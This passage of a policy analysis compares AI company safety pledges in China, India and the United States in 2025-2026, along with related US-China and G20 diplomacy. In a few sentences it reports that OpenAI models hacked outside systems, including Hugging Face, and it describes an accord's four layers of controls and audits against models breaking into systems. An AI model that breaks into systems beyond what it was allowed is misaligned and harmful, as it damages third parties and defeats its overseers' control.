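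Concordia AI found the entries brief and "relatively generic", with little detail about any individual company. Eighteen companies reporting separately on six promises would have produced 108 entries, but there were only 43, so either many companies skipped some promises or CAICT combined similar answers. The second explanation is more likely because Concordia AI calls the entries "common practices". A foreign government could learn from them what Chinese companies typically do, but it would have trouble finding out what a particular company, such as Alibaba, does.

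There is no sign that anyone checked the disclosures. In January 2026, CAICT still described tests and work with third parties as future ways to ensure that companies' disclosures were true.

CAICT could do some of the checking itself. Together with the AIIA and more than 30 organisations, it runs a safety benchmark with over a million test items. In July 2025 it also released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. But most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, according to the newsletter. CAICT's own report, for instance, gives the rate at which language models make things up as more than 10 percent, without naming a model. Readers cannot compare such results with a particular company's account of its testing.

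The examples in CAICT's report also suggest that the disclosures lacked a limit for severe risks comparable to OpenAI's. To illustrate how a company should decide how much frontier risk to accept, CAICT describes OpenAI's framework, which has four risk levels and bars deploying models above the second-lowest level. The Chinese example beside it is Alibaba, which sets compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. If one of the eighteen companies had disclosed a limit like OpenAI's, CAICT would probably have used it.

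At the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, published a risk management framework written with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that copy themselves. A companion report describes tests of 18 leading models for signs of crossing these limits. Elmgren and colleagues called this work a significant step forward for risk evaluation in China, but noted that the field was still far less developed there than in Britain or the United States. The framework and report gave foreign governments much better evidence of Chinese work on severe risks than the company disclosures did, but Chinese companies had not promised to stay within the red lines.

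A year later, two of the best-known signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were still hard for outsiders to assess. Neither answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), though both had promised in December 2024 to be more transparent to "all stakeholders". Two companies outside China, xAI and Mistral, did not reply either. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were the only companies to receive failing grades.

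### What China offered as a state

Proposals for governments headed the 2025 programme. The conference released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its safety proposals include shared platforms for tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. The opening ceremony also launched a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025), the center would provide "international public goods" and help countries build their capacity to govern AI.

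Mutually recognised tests would give other governments far more than the company pledge does, because a country such as Brazil could rely on a Chinese test result instead of a Chinese company's word. But Concordia AI pointed out that the plan came out under the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and that no Chinese agency had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. The plan commits the Chinese government to rather little, although people often treat it as Chinese policy.

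Follow-up on the plan has been uneven. The plan supported the early launch of a United Nations scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and the UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The UN's members made that decision, so China can claim only part of the credit. In a July 2026 report, Fudan University describes China's work around the plan as supplying open-source models, training and infrastructure, and finding industrial uses for AI. Most of that work belongs to the development side of the plan, and the description does not include mutually recognised safety tests.

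The second proposal, for a World AI Cooperation Organization, more clearly came from the state, since Li made it on behalf of the Chinese government (Geopolitechs, 2025). At first the organization had little more than three broad goals and a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. At the ministerial meeting, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, invited other countries to help design it.

Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. President Xi Jinping announced the next day that the organisation had "come into being". That may have been a little early, because agreements like this normally take effect only after enough signatories ratify them, and there is no sign that enough had done so by early December 2026.

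In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She thought the offer would appeal to developing countries that cannot afford the leading American models, but wanted to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that the organisation was gaining real support.

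### Xi's speech and the chair's statement

Xi attended the conference for the first time in July 2026, as DW reported. Kazakhstan's president, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general also spoke at the opening.

The summary of Xi's speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentions neither the company commitments nor CnAISDA. It could have left out a passing mention, but the DigiChina specialists, who discuss his wording closely, do not report one.

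Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. Governments would have to put all of these in place, and he gave companies' voluntary promises no part in them. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, noted in the DigiChina collection that Xi had referred to "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI.

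He also made promises that other governments can check in 2031. Over the next five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and BRICS, and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. These offers are modest. The training comes to about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. Agencies from more than 40 countries had already used the weather system's technology online, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

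The chair's statement also leaves out CnAISDA and the company commitments. The full text, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has fifteen points and ends with the new organisation. China issued the statement on 17 July, according to the official notice in People's Daily's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The conference opened that day and ran until 20 July, so the statement is best read as the host's prepared message, since it cannot reflect what delegates discussed over the following three days.

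The eighth point does address companies. It warns that frontier AI could threaten banks, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and says that leading AI companies worldwide "should advance R&D with prudence", build guardrails into their models and deploy frontier models safely. China directed this call at foreign companies such as OpenAI as well as Chinese ones such as Alibaba, without mentioning that 22 Chinese companies had already signed a safety pledge.

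### Why the pledges were missing

The company pledge had never been at the top of the programme, so its absence from Xi's speech is a smaller change than it may seem. The scale of the state's own offers and the rank of the guests did change. CnAISDA or the AIIA may well have been active in the smaller forums in 2026, but the government made neither part of its main message.

The guests are probably the best explanation. Several of the DigiChina specialists thought China was appealing mainly to developing countries. A Cambodian minister has good reason to want training places and affordable models, but may have less use for Alibaba's promise to run adversarial tests. Xi was also addressing other national leaders, and he could offer them money, training places and a treaty. A pledge drafted by an academy under a ministry would have looked minor beside those offers.

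Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that Beijing promotes a global AI framework built on sovereignty and cooperation between states, with limited attention to nongovernmental actors. This also helps to explain why the pledge was not part of the opening ceremony, but it is less useful for explaining a change between 2025 and 2026, because the preference was not new.

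Regulation may be another reason, because a government preparing stricter rules has less need to advertise voluntary promises. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

The pledge had also made little visible progress. It had 22 signatories in both July 2025 and January 2026. None of the five newcomers was a leading developer of large models, and Moonshot had not signed. Moonshot's absence was awkward by the time of the 2026 conference, when its new model, Kimi K3, caused what Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described as a "firestorm" among American policymakers.

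The Chinese government had reasons to keep using the pledge. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the DigiChina collection that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns about safety. Company promises are an easy way to do that, and foreign experts had noticed them. In February 2026 the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report had highlighted the commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

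The government also had a newer company pledge available on AI agents, one of the main subjects of the 2026 conference. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments on agents under the AIIA's leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the government's main offering on the subject was a global governance initiative from its own internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

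## The New Delhi commitments of 2026

India put a company pledge at the centre of its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, unlike the Chinese government, which kept its companies' pledge out of its main message in Shanghai that July. At the opening ceremony on 19 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. He called the companies' leaders onto the stage, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi joined them there.

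The companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test AI better across languages and cultures. Neither promise deals with the severe risks that companies had pledged in Seoul to manage.

### Who signed

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, names eleven signatories: six American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), one Canadian (Cohere) and four Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Vaishnaw invited twelve leaders to the stage. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count thirteen signatories in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

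All seven foreign companies had already signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, while the four Indian companies had signed neither. No Chinese developer is among the eleven, and few Chinese participants came to the summit. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from the consultancy DGA Group, notes that this was odd, since Chinese laboratories dominate the open-source models that many developing countries are likely to want. Usage data from the signatories may therefore miss much of the AI use in those countries.

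It is unclear who drafted the text. Vaishnaw said the companies had "come together" to make the commitments, while Nolan (2026) wrote in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the Indian government announced them and the companies endorsed them.

### Counting how people use AI

The first promise is that companies will publish statistical insights from anonymised and aggregated usage data (Kumar, 2026), with the stated purpose of helping governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group, the companies are also to develop better measures of how AI spreads through the economy and publish their findings by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

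To do this well, a company would have to sort huge numbers of conversations by task, occupation and place without exposing any individual user. A labour ministry could learn far more from figures that separated call-centre workers in Hyderabad from programmers in Bengaluru than from a few national totals, but either would seem to satisfy the promise. Vaishnaw did not mention a minimum level of detail or a common format when he announced the promise, and without a common format nobody can combine Google's figures with OpenAI's.

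Some companies also cannot see much of the use they are supposed to describe. At the summit, Cohere launched multilingual models that people can download and run on their own devices, and the developer normally has no record of how those models are used there.

Microsoft was already publishing data of this kind. Two days before the announcement, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, by Microsoft executives Smith and Crampton (2026), cited the company's latest report on the spread of AI. The report found that AI usage in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, was about twice that in the Global South, and that the gap was widening. These findings are useful, but a government cannot learn from them which jobs are changing.

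### Testing in more languages

The second promise is to improve how companies evaluate AI across languages, cultures and real-world uses. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, adds that companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages. The companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

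A Microsoft Research survey of existing tests, cited in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), found that many languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark. Companies often translate their tests from English, which can miss what matters locally. For example, tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated health test may leave out the symptoms that worry Indian users.

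A better test takes more work. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, built an evaluation suite called Samiksha with help from India's community health workers, who knew which terms people use when they ask about their health and how long an answer they want. A company that took the second promise seriously would have to repeat something like this for many languages, and for each important use within a language.

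A company could translate one English test into Hindi, run it, and truthfully say that it had strengthened its multilingual evaluations. Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment "a massive step forward" but worry that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want independent testers and want companies to publish detailed results, but the commitment includes neither as IANS and The Asia Group describe it.

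Commercial interest will help companies keep the pledge for some languages. Nolan reported that India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, and any company that wants Indian customers needs models that work in Hindi and Bengali. The pledge could make more difference for languages with few paying customers, but companies have the least reason to keep it for those languages.

### How India presented the pledge

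In the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw calls the pledge "a significant outcome" of the summit and says it puts India "at the forefront of building a global south-led perspective on AI governance".

The claim that the Global South led this pledge is partly fair. India chose the summit's themes, and companies had not promised language coverage to the White House or in Seoul. But of the eleven companies that The Asia Group names, seven are North American and four are Indian. None comes from Africa, Latin America or the rest of Asia, so the Global South's leadership came only from India's government and companies.

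Vaishnaw singled out those four firms by name as "India's own innovators". He referred to the rest only as "leading frontier AI companies" until he called their leaders up by first name ("Sundar, Sam, Dario, Brad"). Sarvam had some claim to be there because it had just introduced a large model that covers 22 Indian languages. Still, presenting the companies together put four much smaller firms on equal terms with Google and OpenAI, much as South Korea's Business Pledge had done for Kakao and SK Telecom.

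At least one newspaper article, The Statesman's *New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments* (2026), wrongly reported that "participating nations" had agreed to the commitments. Vaishnaw had not said this, and other Indian outlets correctly reported a pledge by companies. The mistake is understandable because a minister had announced the commitments as an outcome of an intergovernmental summit, straight after a speech by the French president, and the prime minister had then posed with the signatories. Even when officials describe a company pledge accurately, the staging can lead people to think that governments have promised something.

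The Indian government itself set a target of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, by the end of 2026. On 10 February it had also announced rules on deepfakes that DGA Group ranks among the strictest in the world, with takedown deadlines as short as three hours. India was evidently willing to bind technology companies by law, but it chose voluntary promises for usage data and language testing.

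### The change of subject

The New Delhi pledge's name resembles that of Seoul's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with "Impact" in place of "Safety". Nolan's article describes the two promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". Testing in more languages can be safety work, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. But the published accounts of the pledge mention no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

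The commitments companies made in Seoul still stand. New Delhi was an obvious place to review their progress, since several of the companies still had no safety framework and governments had not agreed on shared thresholds. DGA Group saw no concrete progress there on the standards and evaluations from earlier summits, apart from a planned collection of testing tools. Participants at side events talked a good deal about biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but political and industry leaders largely left these subjects out of their public discussions.

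The best argument for the new agenda is that most countries will never build a frontier model. Their governments need to know whether AI works in their languages, how it will affect employment, and whether they can afford the computing power. A health ministry choosing a chatbot this year needs a test in Marathi more urgently than it needs OpenAI's policy on biological weapons. Singh and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced models should not alone determine what gets discussed, and that rules designed around those companies' concerns could entrench their dominance. Carnegie India helped with one of the summit's working groups, so its scholars are not neutral judges of the result, but their argument is good.

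Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors at the summit had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, however, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

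The case for development justifies putting jobs and languages on the agenda but not dropping severe risks, because the same companies could have made promises about all three. Poorer countries also have reason to worry about severe risks, since a hacking tool or a pathogen built with AI could harm people in countries with no frontier developers to regulate.

### What the governments agreed

Two days after the company pledge, governments released the New Delhi declaration, a political commitment of their own. Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations that had endorsed it. Others joined later, according to Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and Brookings put the total at 92 in March. That was far more than at any earlier summit in the series, and it included China, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to New India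 Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, "the world" had adopted the declaration.

Many governments agreed to the declaration partly because it requires little of them. Its conclusion, as reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The results included a charter on wider access to AI resources, which 25 countries and organisations endorsed, and an online collection of successful uses of AI in fields such as farming and health. On security, the declaration points to voluntary industry-led measures, along with technical solutions and suitable policies. Governments therefore added no obligations of their own to the companies' promises, and relied partly on companies to make more promises.

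Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summits' declarations and found 15 in Bletchley's, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Counting words is a crude method, and the New Delhi declaration does call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust. But the negotiators also seem to have avoided the word "safety". According to the consultancy DGA Group, one working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tests and tools, which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the talks. DGA Group suspects outside pressure but does not say from whom.

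The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, so its endorsement in New Delhi was a diplomatic success for India. At the summit there, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. According to Brookings, he also called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and spoke of working with Congress on a national policy. Brookings interprets the American endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation.

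The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government that rejects international rules can still sign a declaration that contains none. It can also accept company pledges, since the promises six American firms made in New Delhi did not commit the US government to anything. The US government itself mostly offered help with buying American technology. Its offers included export finance and a "Tech Corps" of people to help partner countries use AI, and Kratsios told his audience that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available.

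### Follow-up before Geneva

Companies have until the Geneva summit to publish the usage data, so one that has published nothing yet has not broken its promise. So far, it is hard to attribute the work that fits the two promises to the pledge. Microsoft was reporting on the spread of AI before it signed. At the time of the summit, Anthropic announced a new office in Bengaluru and locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organisations working in India. When Bhatia and colleagues looked at multilingual testing in April, their main examples of good practice were Samiksha and Microsoft's survey of existing tests, but they did not present either as a result of the commitments.

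The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework. India is not a G7 member, so the follow-up to a pledge that its minister called Global South-led may depend on a questionnaire designed for a group of rich countries. A practical advantage is that four of the signatories had already used it. But companies write these reports themselves, so a government that wants to know whether a model works in Marathi will also need the test results, and preferably the test itself.

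## The White House accord of September 2026 and American diplomacy

In September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi summit, President Trump and President Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. On 29 September, four days after their summit ended, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Only the companies took on duties under the accord, though it is easy to confuse with the US government's promises to China because Trump announced both. There is no public sign that American officials have offered the accord to another government.

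### From the summit to the accord

AI companies had spent much of September talking about slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump was less worried, telling reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins."

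The summit in Washington began on 23 September. In New York on the same day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI. On 24 September Xi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the White House state dinner that day.

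The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese announcement still called it AI.

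On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term and signed the accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company on the same day that Altman gave the main speech at its developer conference. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported during that speech that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

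### Four layers of control

The document has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

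1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
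4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, with internal checks, outside auditors and a committee of directors. This sensible structure makes it harder for executives to ignore a warning, as OpenAI's reportedly had. But an auditor who checks a company's controls finds out whether they work as the company intended, not whether a model is safe enough to release. The published accounts of the accord mention no level of risk at which a company must stop, though all six companies had already accepted the principle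 of such a limit by signing the Seoul commitments.

The accord is narrower than the eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, but firmer about supervision. It requires an independent outside auditor who reports to a committee, though the companies apparently choose the auditor themselves. The 2023 list left open who would do the auditing. The accord also deals directly with models that break into systems on their own initiative, while the 2023 list was mostly about testing for dangerous capabilities. Published accounts of the accord include no counterpart to the 2023 promises to report publicly on new models, share information about risks with governments, protect model weights or label AI-generated content.

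The list of companies is also shorter than in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which were among the first seven signatories that year, did not sign this time. xAI signed, though it was not among the sixteen signatories in 2023.

It is unclear who wrote the accord. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" it from the companies, while Mascellino writes that the White House "secured" it. Both words suggest government pressure, but the accord's structure requires little of a large company that already has auditors and a board. The text emerged from a White House roundtable between the president and the executives, which is not quite the process that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had called for in June. Responding to an earlier Trump order on AI, Lehane wanted safety frameworks to develop through "democratic institutions" with broad input, Fortune (2026) reported.

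All four layers of the accord are tasks for companies. There is no report that President Trump promised anything in return, such as government testing or a federal office to receive the audits, although his signature makes the accord look like an agreement between the government and the industry.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but neither description gives it legal force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. If Meta never hires an external auditor, the accord provides no penalty and makes no official responsible for checking.

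Trump told reporters that the authorities, including the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, would "nab" people who used frontier models for harm. He was talking about bad actors, not companies that quietly skip an audit. As Duball points out, he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can still treat a broken public promise as deception, but Trump's praise for the industry's "tremendous self-policing" has given it little encouragement to do so.

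Trump also said that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He meant this as an argument for letting companies police themselves, but it applies equally to the external auditors the companies had just agreed to let in. An outsider who can audit OpenAI for its board could presumably do the same for a government.

The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", and Amodei added that ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished.

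Outside opinion was also divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the House's earlier report on AI obsolete.

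Companies can still face legal consequences for what their models do. OpenAI, for instance, faces a class action in California because its models hacked Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on existing law and would not need the accord to win.

### The suit over a slowdown

The companies had their own reason to want the president's name on a joint pledge. On 18 September, eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

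American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and customers who lose money from such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. The subscribers may have trouble proving an agreement, since executives can say similar things in public without having arranged it. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers reason to worry about any joint work on safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

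Government sponsorship helps reduce the companies' antitrust risk. They can present their regular meetings on standards as part of a public commitment that the president signed, and it would be awkward for his own Department of Justice to prosecute them for those meetings. The accord's promise to hire auditors is also safer than a promise to delay new models, because it restricts competition much less. This may be one reason the accord does not include a slowdown, although Trump's views are enough to explain it.

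A president's approval does not give companies antitrust immunity, however, and private customers can still sue. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval would not have protected oil companies that had conspired to raise prices. There is no report that the accord came with a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

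The legal dispute also matters to other countries. The standards meetings are the part of the accord most likely to produce something they could adopt, and companies that fear a lawsuit may keep those meetings vague.

### What Washington promised Beijing

The American government's own promises that week were to China.

| Promise | Who made it | Who can complain if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | The US and Chinese governments | Either government, to the other |
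| A channel for AI incidents | The US and Chinese governments | Either government, to the other |
| Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies | Anyone in public, but nobody has a formal role |
| Regular meetings on safety standards | Six companies | Mainly the other companies |

The dialogue and the channel are only political commitments, which the governments announced in separate statements. They are still proper national contributions, because a government can send officials to meetings and answer calls without OpenAI's permission.

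ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw its working-level arrangements as an attempt to make relations more stable. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", even though both countries want to avoid a catastrophe.

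Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

The channel also depends on companies. The American government can warn China about a runaway model only if it knows about the model, and the developer will usually know first. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, reports on a company's controls go to its board. He mentions no duty to alert the government. If a model under test in California broke into a hospital network in Chengdu, the developer might tell the American government at once, and several companies have disclosed such incidents to the public. But the accord would have been an obvious place to promise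 this, and the promise would have made the companies' pledge support the state's.

### The November talks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" in the dialogue for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

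Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the Chinese government understood it the same way, this was a bigger promise than anything in the September announcements. But the official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),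 does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

These accounts describe what the leaders discussed. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session that the two governments had announced for November.

### A domestic pledge, so far

None of these accounts mentions the accord. Bessent came closest when he spoke of best practices for testing, since the companies that signed the accord have much of the American expertise in testing. He could have raised the accord in private, but on the public evidence it is a domestic pledge.

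Members of Biden's cabinet began promoting the 2023 commitments abroad within three days. More than two months after Trump's accord, his cabinet is not known to have done the same. His officials may see little use in offering the accord as a first draft of an international code, since they have told other governments, most bluntly in New Delhi, that they reject global governance of AI.

The accord still matters to other countries. Five of the signatories develop frontier models used worldwide, and the sixth, Nvidia, supplies the chips that many developers train them on. If external auditors make these companies more careful, people in Kenya and Japan will also be safer, whether or not anyone presented the accord to their governments. Those governments would have trouble finding out whether the audits had this effect, though, because no requirement to publish them has been reported.

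The accord also gives American diplomats an answer when others ask what the United States is doing about frontier AI. They can point to a text the president signed while arguing that nobody needs a new regulator. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A pledge that adds auditors without limiting the pace of development fits that position.

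### The American position at the G20

The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, set out its position four weeks before the accord. On 1 September, as innovation ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. As Stan observes, this is a position about procedure. The American government was trying to keep members from creating institutions that might write rules, and was not offering rules that it preferred.

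Company leaders were due to join the ministers at the meeting, Altman and Huang in person and Musk by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. The warning was awkward for Washington because it came from the kind of international body that the United States considers unnecessary for AI.

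The ministers reached consensus on a statement that includes the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), the principles call for governments to invest in basic research, help turn discoveries into products and encourage "trusted adoption". Governments should use existing rules for each sector where appropriate, and write new ones only for problems that are really new. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave delivery drones as an example, because existing aviation rules were not written for large numbers of them.

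This was a partial success for the United States. The principles' preference for existing rules makes a new AI regulator harder to justify, but as IANS describes them, they do not rule one out. A government could also argue that a model that breaks into other companies' networks without being instructed to is at least as novel as a delivery drone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick admitted that politics had complicated the negotiations, and broad wording was probably necessary to get everyone to agree.

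The principles are addressed to governments. People from Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind spoke to the ministers, but IANS mentions no company pledge among the results. The ministers could not have welcomed the accord because it did not yet exist.

The G20 leaders have their first chance to do so in Miami. As of 5 December, they were due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort owned by the president's family, according to Ceballos. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. Zachioti (2026) reported in *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20* that the American government did not invite the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. That decision may have nothing to do with AI, but it suggests that the host is not eager to give international institutions more work. If the leaders' statement welcomes the accord, or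 the American government cites it at the summit as its answer on safety, a domestic pledge will have become a national contribution.

### Britain's plan for its own presidency

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States. On the eve of the UN General Assembly in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters that his government would use the presidency to broker a worldwide agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China, and because of the expertise in its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

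Burnham said warnings from people who understood AI had made him think again, but that he did not want to be a "doom-monger". Trump has called warnings of existential danger from AI a "HOAX", and Burnham planned to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

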